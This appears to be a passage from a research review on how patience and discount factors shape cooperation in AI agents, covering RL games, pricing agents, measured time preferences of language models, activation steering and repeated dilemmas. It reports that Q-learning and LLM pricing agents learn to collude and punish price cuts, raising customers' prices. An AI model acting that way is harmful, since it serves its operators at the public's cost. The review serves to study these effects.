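An early result from artificial intelligence shows the same reversal. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of programs on two simple video games using deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward from each action. Each program learned separately and treated the other as part of its environment. The usual discount factor was 0.99 per step, and a game lasted 1,000 steps.

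In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam that removes a rival for a while after two hits. Hitting a rival earns nothing directly, so Leibo and colleagues counted frequent use of the beam as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The researchers counted hunting alone as defection.

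In both games, agents with higher discount factors defected more readily. In Gathering, this is likely because removing a rival benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself. Suppose an agent gives up one apple now to aim the beam, then collects an extra tenth of an apple on each of 25 steps, starting five steps later. The attack is worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.99, where the extra apples are worth about 2.1 apples now, but not at 0.8, where they are worth only 0.16.

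When apples were very abundant, even the programs with high discount factors did not learn to attack. A single player could not pick apples as fast as they grew back, so removing the rival brought no extra apples.

The result for Wolfpack is harder to understand, and Leibo and colleagues do not explain it. One way for the wolves to cooperate was for one to find the prey and wait for its partner, and waiting for a larger reward should appeal more to a patient agent. Changing the discount factor also changes how hard the rewards are to learn, so the result may reflect a learning problem more than a preference for hunting alone.

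Network size had a different effect from patience. Programs with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where the difficult skill is aiming at a rival, but less in Wolfpack, where the difficult skill is coordinating a hunt. A more capable program may therefore cooperate more or less, depending on whether cooperation or defection is harder to learn, and one cannot tell which is harder from the program's discount factor.

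These programs also lacked the memory that repeated-game strategies require. Each acted only on its current view of the screen, so it could not track who had attacked it and punish them later. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes reciprocity as a central aim of later research. The aim is an agent that cooperates with partners who do the same and resists those who try to exploit it, including partners it never met in training. Pricing experiments show how much remembering the other side's behaviour can matter.

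### Sellers who cooperate at their customers' expense

Sellers who keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts the others are cooperating in the repeated-game sense. Patience helps them do this, and their customers pay higher prices as a result. Whether patience counts as good for cooperation therefore depends on whose payoffs the observer includes.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let pairs of Q-learning programs compete by setting prices. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered both programs' prices from the previous period. The researchers measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that the programs earned, from 0 per cent at competitive prices to 100 per cent at monopoly prices. With a discount factor of 0.95, the average was 85 per cent.

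The figure fell smoothly as the researchers lowered the discount factor, reaching 16 per cent at 0.35. Little collusion remained at that point, because the programs could choose only certain prices and roughly competitive pricing could still produce a figure of about 12 per cent. The grim-trigger threshold for monopoly prices in this market is about 0.40, but the figure began falling well above that. Below 0.35 it rose slightly, contrary to the theory. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the learning rule, in which the discount factor also affects how fast new experience replaces old.

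To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that neither could punish the other, collusion almost vanished even though the discount factor was still high.

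Prices can also stay high without such threats. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between genuine collusion, which sellers sustain by reward and punishment, and spurious collusion, in which they fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Spurious colluders look patient because they have learned badly, just as a poor forecaster can look impatient. Forcing a price cut and watching the response, as Calvano and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two kinds of collusion.

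Some pricing programs have no discount factor. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studies sellers that learn to maximise their average profit per period, so the researcher has to choose a discount factor to judge whether a seller could gain by cutting its price. The paper uses 0.95. At lower values, more price cuts would look profitable, even though the sellers' behaviour would be the same.

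Patience also affects when sellers collude. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, placed Q-learning sellers in a market that switched at random between high and low demand. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is high because it wins more sales, so collusion then requires more patience, meaning a higher discount factor. Sellers with a high discount factor mostly learned to keep the same high price throughout. Those with a medium one cut prices almost to the competitive level when demand was high and kept them fairly high when it was low. Someone who observed these sellers only during high demand would conclude that they never colluded.

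#### Language models as sellers

Sellers that run on language models can also end up colluding. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses work by Fish and colleagues on whether such sellers reach prices above the competitive level when nobody has told them to collude. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how the answer depends on patience. They wrote a discount factor into each seller's instructions and showed it up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits. The main experiments used a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition, and a smaller set used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five. The average prices, compared with the competitive price of $1.47, were:

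| Discount factors in the instructions | DeepSeek sellers | GPT-5-mini sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 22% higher | 57% higher |
| 0.95 and 0 | 10% higher | 36% higher |
| 0 and 0 | About the same | 29% lower |

Prices moved in the predicted direction for both models, but theory does not explain their levels. The patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged $2.31 on average, above the $1.92 that would have maximised their joint profit. The sellers with a discount factor of 0 charged $1.05, just above their cost of $1, although a seller who cares only about today's profit should charge more. The mixed pairs are also puzzling, because grim trigger can't sustain high prices if one seller ignores the future. In one typical DeepSeek run, the impatient seller averaged $1.60 and its rival averaged $1.65, although the impatient seller's most profitable price in a single round would have been about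 $1.55.

The number in the instructions thus seems to have affected the models' general approach to pricing as well as the weight they gave later profits. Other instructions could outweigh it. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, their average price fell to $1.04. Prices among patient DeepSeek sellers were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, but only 3 per cent above it with five. The main experiments used only the two extreme discount factors, so they do not show how patient these sellers must be before they collude.

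Evidence from real markets fits the idea that both sellers have to take part. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins in local two-firm markets rose after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The finding doesn't isolate patience, since the software may also have helped the firms watch each other's prices and respond faster.

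### Predicting the direction in a new setting

These cases suggest a way to predict whether patience will increase or reduce cooperation in a new setting:

1. Decide which choice counts as cooperative, and towards whom. High prices are cooperative towards a rival seller but not towards customers.
2. For the agent making the choice, list what each option pays at each date, and subtract the payoffs of cooperating from those of defecting.
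3. Ask whether a betrayed partner could find out, would still be able to retaliate and would want to. If so, include the retaliation among the later payoffs.
4. If defecting brings a gain now and losses later, patience favours cooperation. If it brings a loss now and gains later, patience favours defection.

Applied to the cases in this report, the procedure gives these predictions:

| Setting | Who pays now | Who gains later | Can a betrayed partner retaliate? | Effect of more patience |
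|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | The cooperator, who passes up a quick gain | Both players | Yes | More cooperation |
| Fight that eliminates the loser | Both sides | The winner | No | More fighting |
| Choice between two treaties | Both states, while they hold out | Whichever holds out longer | Only once a treaty is in force | Longer delay |
| Gathering with scarce apples | The attacker, who stops collecting | The attacker | Not by remembering the attack | More attacks |
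| Common pot that pays now, with the cost a year later | Whoever keeps tokens and gets less from the pot | The same person | No | Smaller contributions |
| Sellers keeping prices high | Sellers, who pass up extra sales | Sellers | Rival sellers can | More collusion |

The procedure wrongly predicts that patient wolves in Wolfpack would wait for each other. It assumes that agents know the consequences of their choices, but a program that is still learning may not. It also predicts only a tendency, since patience does not guarantee cooperation.

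Some choices have costs and gains that alternate, and then the effect of patience can reverse. Suppose a raid on a neighbour costs 1 to prepare, brings in 4 in the next round and provokes retaliation that costs 3.5 in the round after that. Its value is

−1 + 4δ − 3.5δ²,

which is positive only when δ is between about 0.37 and 0.77. A very impatient agent won't pay for the preparations, and a very patient one is deterred by the retaliation, so only agents of moderate patience attack. If the raid leaves the neighbour unable to retaliate, the last term disappears and every agent with a discount factor above 0.25 attacks, including the most patient.

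## Measuring the discount rates of language models

Keppo and colleagues told their language-model sellers how much weight to give future profits. Other researchers have tried to measure how patient language models are without such instructions, mostly by asking them the questions that psychologists and economists ask people. Some estimates suggest that models are more patient than people, while others imply that models treat money due in a month as nearly worthless.

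### What "in 30 days" means to a model

Researchers measure a language model's discount rate in much the same way as a person's. They send the model a choice, such as $80 now or $100 in 30 days, and ask for a one-word answer. Models usually answer with some randomness, so researchers often ask each question several times and record how often the model picks the later reward. They can also start a new conversation for each question so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

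It is less clear what a model's answers are about. Nobody pays the model, it has nothing to buy, and it does not wait. Unless it keeps a memory of past conversations, it is in the same state whether the next question arrives a second or 30 days later. A person answering a hypothetical question can draw on experience with real money. Researchers can also check the method by paying other people for the same choices, but they have no paid choices by a model to compare with its answers about money.

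A discount rate fitted to a model's answers describes a pattern in its text, and that pattern may depend on the role the prompt assigns. Researchers have asked models to answer as survey participants, advise a user, play a job seeker, and state which of two outcomes they would prefer. A model could give patient advice and also imitate an impatient survey participant without contradicting itself. The rate can still be useful, because someone who asks a model whether to draw a pension early will want to know how it tends to weigh money now against money later.

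### Early models that looked impatient

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told each model to act as a survey participant paid in "tokens" and offered it a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number later. The extra wait ranged from one month to three years, and the later reward grew at a yearly interest rate of between 5 and 200 per cent. They posed the questions in 22 languages and listed the sooner reward first in half of the trials. Because models sometimes replied that they had no preferences, Goli and Singh began every conversation with an invented reply in which the model agreed to take part.

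GPT-3.5's choices depended on the delay but not on the size of the later reward, so no discount rate can describe them. The model was no more likely to wait three extra years for 27,000 tokens than for 1,157.

GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but its estimated discount rates were considerably higher than people's, which were below 100 per cent a year in every study Goli and Singh used for comparison. In a further 13,860 trials, they asked GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before choosing. This made it more patient, but still less patient than people. Both models were also more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can refer to the future without a special verb form. Some researchers have reported the same pattern among human speakers, so the models may have learned it from those speakers' writing.

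### A hyperbolic curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how the weight models give to future money changes with delay. They offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a smooth curve to the choices and found the later sum at which the model would pick either option half the time. They divided $1,000 by that sum to get the weight.

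The weights for all the delays form a discount curve. The researchers fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to each model's curve. The curve of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely followed a hyperbola. As models' scores on a general knowledge test rose, the hyperbola fitted their curves better and the exponential fitted them worse.

Mazeika and colleagues left out of the main analysis any model whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the remaining models. They also interpret the hyperbolic shape as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but a hyperbolic curve can also give the future little weight. A hyperbola with a k of 1 per month gives a payment in 60 months a weight of 0.016, while an exponential with a monthly δ of 0.99 gives it 0.55.

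The shape could also have other causes. People's answers look hyperbolic partly because people miscalculate, and a model trained on human writing may reproduce the result of those errors. The test could not distinguish a falling discount rate from the sub-additivity that Read found in people, because the sooner payment was always immediate.

### Choices that fit no discount curve

Many models make less orderly choices than GPT-4o. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave several smaller open models choices between sums of $6 to $85, with delays of up to 180 days. They estimated how the chance of choosing the later reward depended on the delay and on the premium for waiting. An agent that discounts at all should require a larger premium for a longer delay.

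Most of the models did not follow this pattern, including several that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3-4B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, required a smaller premium for longer delays. Such a model might turn down an extra 50 per cent for waiting a month but accept an extra 40 per cent for waiting six months. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the clearest orderly pattern, but the premiums it required changed when the researchers switched its written-out reasoning on or off.

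*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a short instruction could shift a model's discount factor. The study gave 12 models a list of eight choices between sums of around 20 cents, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the number of the question at which they would first switch to the later option. The possible discount factors ran from 0.62 to 0.95. The study compared each model's average when told to be future-oriented with its average when told to be present-oriented.

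Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, came close to the largest difference the list allowed, 0.33. Both also became more patient when told to play a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine living through a disaster. The other ten models moved much less, and GPT-4o tended to discount *more* when told to be future-oriented. Some models gave the same number every time, while others gave answers that varied so widely that Mazyaki and colleagues compare these models to random number generators.

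The list does not capture some differences in patience. A discount factor of 0.95 over four weeks compounds to only 0.51 over a year, so a model that values next year at 0.9 would get the same score as one that doesn't discount at all. Because the model reports only a single switching point, the method also cannot show whether it would answer the eight questions consistently if asked them one by one.

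### Patience inferred from a job search

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tried to infer models' patience from a job-search problem that doesn't mention saving or waiting for a payment. They asked models to play an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and a new job offer every day. The worker can accept the offered wage permanently or keep searching, and has a small chance of dying each day. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage.

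Suppose the benefit is $50 a day, offers of $100 and $200 are equally likely, and there is no risk of death. Accepting $100 is worth 100/(1 − δ). If the worker is just willing to accept that offer, refusing it is worth $50 today plus the average value of tomorrow's offer, so

100/(1 − δ) = 50 + 150δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 100 = 50 + 100δ, so δ = 0.5. A model that accepts $100 behaves as if its daily discount factor were at most 0.5.

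Cook and colleagues gave many versions of this problem to eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They first checked whether each model had a clear wage threshold. The largest, Google's Gemma 3, nearly always did, while the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost any offer. Where they could calculate a discount factor, the average for each model and prompt version was generally between 0.2 and 0.8. Estimates for the same model and prompt typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3.

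These daily discount factors are implausibly low. At 0.8 a day, $100 in 30 days would be worth 12 cents today. The prompt also told the model to maximise its lifetime income, so a model that followed this instruction exactly would discount only for the risk of dying. The low factors probably reflect a failure to work out how much the next offers are worth, which makes them a case of as-if discounting.

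Gemma 3's estimated discount factor was 0.26 lower when the unemployment benefit exceeded the average wage on offer. If the estimate measured a stable preference, it should not depend on such details of the job market.

### Two estimates from one questionnaire

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave Kirby's 27-item questionnaire to four models. Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude each had a discount rate (k) of 0.0016 a day, and Qwen3-4B had one of 0.0025. People without a drug dependence have a rate of about 0.013, five to eight times as high, so the models were more patient than people on this questionnaire.

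The researchers then varied the later sum in each questionnaire item, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find where each Qwen model would change its answer. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 26 of the 27 items, but its median k was now 0.018 and its mean 0.076. Qwen3-8B changed its answer on only eight items, with a median k of 0.057. Both models thus looked more patient than people on the original items and less patient when the amounts varied.

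Asking the models for reasons changed the results again. The number of items with a switching point fell to ten for Qwen3-4B and rose from eight to twelve for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $85 in a week, giving possible inflation as one reason, and still chose the $31 when the later sum was $620.

The written reasons did not always match the choice. When told to answer as a heroin patient, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose the later reward. In another case, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days. When the later sum was $925, it chose to wait, but gave almost the same argument for taking the money today. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model's explanation shows how it weighed the delay.

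### Why the estimates conflict

Converting the estimates to the present value of $100 in 30 days makes them easier to compare:

| Who was choosing | Method and estimate | Value now of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the early Danish study | Money choices, 28% a year | $98 |
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | Kirby questionnaire, k = 0.0016 a day | $95 |
| Qwen3-4B | Kirby questionnaire, k = 0.0025 a day | $93 |
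| People without a drug dependence | Kirby questionnaire, k = 0.013 a day | $72 |
| Qwen3-4B | Search for switching points, median k = 0.018 a day | $65 |
| Qwen3-8B | Search for switching points, median k = 0.057 a day | $37 |
| Open models at the patient end of the range | Job search, δ = 0.8 a day | $0.12 |

Studies disagree about whether models are more patient than people partly because the human figures depend on who was studied and on the sums and delays they were offered. A k of 0.0016 a day, or about 58 per cent over a year, indicates more patience than the k of 0.013 (about 475 per cent over a year) found among people who took Kirby's questionnaire, but less than that of the Danish adults. The human rates that Goli and Singh used were also far lower than Kirby's.

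Newer models may also be more patient than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But these studies tested different generations with different questions, so a difference between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude in 2026 could come from the newer model, the different test, or both.

The wording of a problem can have a large effect on a model's estimated discount factor. Cook and colleagues rewrote the job search as a decision about when to sell a financial asset that pays a regular dividend, without changing the underlying mathematics. The estimated discount factor was 0.46 higher in the job-search version than in the asset version for one Mistral model, but 0.52 lower for OLMo 2, from the research institute AllenAI.

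Telling a model to play a particular person has inconsistent effects. Cook and colleagues gave models detailed descriptions of people with different backgrounds and attitudes to risk, but these hardly changed the models' decisions. In the Kirby questionnaire, an instruction to answer as a heroin patient raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models, which is roughly what the difference between real patients and other people would suggest. But when Qwen3-8B also wrote out its reasoning, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 items and explained that delaying gratification might help its recovery. It seems to have imitated the advice given to patients more than the choices patients make.

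The order of the options can matter more than the rewards. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years, in one part of a test that otherwise added deadlines. For some models, the share of answers that favoured the ten-year reward depended heavily on which option came first:

| Model | Ten-year reward listed second | Ten-year reward listed first |
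|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to choose whichever option is listed second, so a researcher who always listed the sooner reward first would conclude that it was extremely patient. Averaged over both orders, it chose the later reward 62 per cent of the time, but this mostly reflects the same tendency rather than a mild preference for waiting.

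Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that has to pick one option may express indifference by choosing according to the order of the options. GPT-4o, for example, always chose the first option when offered $3,000 or a car, but it consistently took the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. The same test could show whether a model with an order effect has a time preference. If the model chooses the later reward in both orders when that reward is large enough, and rejects it in both orders when it is small enough, then the order effect probably marks an indifference point.

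### Telling a preference from a recited answer

A model may also recognise the question. The classic discounting experiments and their results are widely published, and a model trained on that literature can answer as an economics student would. Cook and colleagues found that many models immediately identified the job search as a textbook problem, published by the economist John McCall in 1970. They used the versions about selling a good or an asset to make recognition less likely.

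If a model's patience changes when researchers disguise a standard problem, its original answer may have come partly from textbook treatments of that problem. But the disguise also changes the subject, and people discount differently in different areas of life, so the new subject could explain the change. Testing several disguises would be more informative than testing one. A model with its own preference should give similar discount rates in all the unfamiliar versions, even if its rate in the textbook version differs.

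A stricter test would use a model's answers on one task to predict its choices on another. A model with a k of 0.0016 a day values a dollar tomorrow at about 0.998 of a dollar today, so in the job-search example it should refuse $100 and hold out for $200. If it accepts the $100, its questionnaire answers may not reflect a preference that guides its other choices, or it may have miscalculated the value of waiting. To help distinguish these explanations, the researcher can tell the model how much a worker who keeps searching can expect to earn. A model that had only miscalculated should then refuse the $100.

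Human-like results, such as GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve and the greater patience of models when prompted in German, are weak evidence of a preference because imitation would produce them too. Sensitivity to the size of the reward is somewhat better evidence. GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year reward 62.5 per cent of the time when it was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000, as an agent weighing amount against delay should. But a model could also make the same choices by calculating the rate of return and comparing it with a rate it had read about.

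Instructions make it harder to tell whether a model has a time preference of its own. Mazyaki and colleagues used them to shift two reasoning models almost all the way from impatience to patience. Those models may have had no preference, or they may have had one and followed the instructions instead. An actor who plays a spendthrift still has her own savings habits, and researchers can observe them offstage. For a model, the closest equivalent would be its behaviour in long tasks where it has to give up something real early to do better later, and where nobody has mentioned patience.

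### Finding and changing temporal preference inside a model

With an open model, researchers can also examine the calculations that produce a choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which processes text in 36 successive layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell short-term from long-term answers using the model's activations. At layer 26, it was right 99.2 per cent of the time. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, they ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checked whether the choice changed. A few components had the strongest effects, including the attention step of layer 24, which combines information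 from different parts of the text.

Four methods of this kind all pointed to layers 17 to 35, but that range is more than half of the model, so the location is not very precise. The same layers also carried information about the reliability of a chain of reasoning, so they are not specific to time preference.

In these layers, the activations represented time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. At the point where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, this ordering became a binary preference for the short or the long term. The model therefore represents time in finer detail than its choices show, which may be why changing the delay often has so little effect on its answers.

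Researchers can try to change the preference by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations as it runs. To find the pattern, they subtract the average activations for short-term answers from those for long-term ones. Adding it at layer 22 multiplied the odds that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 would favour a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Steering was most effective at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the classifier worked best. At slightly higher strengths, the model's writing got worse.

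Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested whether such a pattern also changes choices about money. They derived it from 400 questions about short-term and long-term plans, such as what to consider when developing a roadmap, and added it to the larger Qwen3-32B. They then asked the model to advise a user who could take one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. For each delay, they estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to be indifferent, and averaged the results:

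| Steering at layer 40 | Average ratio of later to immediate sum at indifference | Share of answers that favoured waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Strongly towards the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

The effect was largest at long delays. With strong short-term steering, the model always recommended an immediate payment over one in ten years, even when the later one was 100 times as large. Adding a random pattern of the same strength had a much smaller effect, in no consistent direction, so the shifts did not come merely from disturbing the model.

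The pattern came from questions about plans but also changed advice about money, so the two kinds of choice must depend on some of the same activations. Mráz and Shenk caution that the pattern may represent more than time, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term ones more urgent and practical. The strongest steering was also large, at 36 to 63 per cent of the usual size of the activations, depending on the layer.

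The same pattern also affected how well the model planned. On a test that required complete travel itineraries, moderate steering towards the long term increased the share of common-sense checks that the itineraries passed, and steering towards the short term reduced it. Very strong long-term steering also reduced it, probably because the model's writing became less coherent. The improvement under moderate steering suggests that the pattern affects more than how much the model values later rewards.

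Steering works better in some models than in others. Cook and colleagues used a similar method in the job search and changed the estimated discount factor of Microsoft's Phi 4 over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but Gemma 3's hardly changed at any steering strength. They tried separate patterns meant to represent patience and risk tolerance, and neither was clearly more effective. Waiting in a job search also involves risk, so the two traits are difficult to separate there.

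Steering can change a model's choices, but this does not show that the unsteered model has a stable preference. To test for one, researchers could measure how strongly the pattern used for steering is present in the unsteered model before it answers, and check whether that strength predicts its choice when they change the wording, the language or the order of the options.

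## Whether language models cooperate more when the future matters more

Researchers have included a continuation probability or a discount factor in the prompt of a repeated dilemma to test whether language models cooperate more when future rounds matter more. Some models respond roughly as theory predicts, while others cooperate or defect regardless of the number.

### A discount factor in the prompt

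Suppose we prompt a model to maximise its total score against a grim-trigger partner, with the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). The critical probability of another round is 0.5, so the model should cooperate if the prompt gives a 90 per cent chance and defect if it gives a 25 per cent chance. A model that switches in this way has followed its instructions and worked out what they imply, but it hasn't shown any patience of its own.

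A model has a discount factor only if it is disposed to weigh later outcomes consistently when nobody supplies a number. A model without this disposition could still calculate perfectly with any stated factor. It could also give patient advice about pensions and still fail to predict that defecting now will reduce its later score. Experiments that state the factor therefore test how well a model calculates and follows instructions, which is closer to foresight than to patience.

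### When the game will probably end soon

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI and Google in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten simple programs, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. They used the payoffs above, told the models the chance that each match would end after any round, and asked for a reason with every move. Each tournament had five phases, and successful players gained copies of themselves between phases. The models cooperated at these rates:

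| Continuation probability | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63% | 85% | 81% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 47% | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| 0.25 | – | 2% | – | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost constantly at the lowest continuation probability, the only one below the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5. Its few cooperative moves there were all in the opening round of a match. GPT-4o mini cooperated more when the future mattered least, and never defected first. One of its explanations included the 75 per cent chance of the game ending, but it still cooperated, with the justification that doing so "could foster trust".

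Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and the mix of opponents changed from phase to phase, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-4o mini died out after two phases of the shortest games, so its 96 per cent comes from only 194 decisions. Still, neither problem could plausibly produce a 94-point gap between two models.

The models' explanations suggest why they differed. In a sample from the shortest games, Gemini mentioned how long the game might last in 146 of 148 explanations, and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning drives the choices. That is plausible for Gemini, but the discounting questionnaires showed that a model's written reasons do not always match its choice.

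Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared six models with the people in Dal Bó's 2005 experiment. They copied its design closely, even telling each model that it was an undergraduate at UCLA. The payoffs were T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10, which give a grim-trigger threshold of 0.54 and a risk-dominance threshold of 0.67. Some games had a fixed length and others continued with a stated probability:

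| Player | Exactly one round | Continuation probability 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

A game of exactly one round is the same as a game with a continuation probability of zero. People treated them alike, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rose from 38 to 100 per cent when the instructions mentioned a probability. Each figure is based on only 32 decisions, but the difference is too large to be chance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future prompts models to cooperate even when there are no further rounds.

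Raising the probability from 0 to 0.75 increased cooperation by 29 percentage points among people and by an average of 5 points among the models. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose at both steps, and its total increase was just 3 points.

The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 rarely cooperated even at 0.75, where cooperation was both an equilibrium and risk-dominant. They may still have taken the future into account. The six models played one another, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated so consistently that it can rarely have retaliated. Against a partner that doesn't retaliate, defecting earns 100 points per round instead of 65, so even a patient player does best by always defecting. Because the partners varied, the cooperation rates don't show how each model would have responded to a partner that punished defection.

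### Reputation among strangers

Two players who never meet again can't punish each other, but others can refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a donation game. In each round, a donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Both players then switch roles and move on to new partners.

If everyone refuses to help known defectors, a donor who helps pays c now and can expect b in the next round, and the same exchange repeats every two rounds. Helping is worth

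(−c + δb)/(1 − δ²),

and refusing is worth 0 because nobody will help her again. She should therefore help if δ ≥ c/b. If the benefit is four times the cost, a discount factor of 0.25 is enough. The condition holds only if news of her behaviour reaches her future partners. Without it, a self-interested donor should never help, however patient she is.

Zhu and colleagues told eight models to maximise their own long-term payoff with a discount factor of 0.99. In some games, recipients could post a public message about how the donor had treated them. These are the shares of donors who helped:

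| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models often helped when helping could benefit them, and never when it could not. The researchers also varied the stated discount factor in the games with messages. Cooperation generally rose with the factor, most clearly in the reasoning models, where it collapsed when the factor was very low. The models explicitly worked through the stated factor in some of their notes. This is the best evidence here that models can use a stated weight on the future to form a sensible policy.

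The benchmark *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. In single-round games, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 in single-round games, 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, and between 0.23 and 0.32 when partners changed but could see each other's records.

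The researchers also tested continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. The probability made no difference to cooperation when models had a fixed partner, and the researchers cite the same finding by Pal and colleagues. Models with changing partners cooperated *more* when the game was more likely to end.

The payoffs help explain the result for fixed partners. They were T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which puts the grim-trigger threshold at 0.5 and the risk-dominance threshold at 0.67. All three continuation probabilities are above both thresholds, so a model that calculated correctly could cooperate at each of them. People do cooperate more as the probability rises further above the risk-dominance threshold, but a model that already predicts that its partner will cooperate has no reason to change. The newer models defected in single-round games and cooperated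 much more in repeated ones, so they clearly respond to whether there are future rounds. The experiment doesn't show whether they would cooperate less if the game were likely to end soon.

The reversed result for changing partners may come from the length of the games. Tewolde and colleagues report that models cooperated more with partners who had no history than with partners who had just cooperated. On average, opening rounds make up 30 per cent of rounds at a continuation probability of 0.7, but 10 per cent at 0.9. Shorter games could therefore raise the average cooperation rate even if the models ignored the continuation probability. A stated discount factor would avoid this problem because it changes the weight of later rounds without changing how many the models play.

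### One model, three ways of deciding

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, chose a continuation probability at which cooperation would be an equilibrium, then changed how the model made its decisions. Two copies of the open model Qwen 3.5-27B played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −5. The game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after each round.

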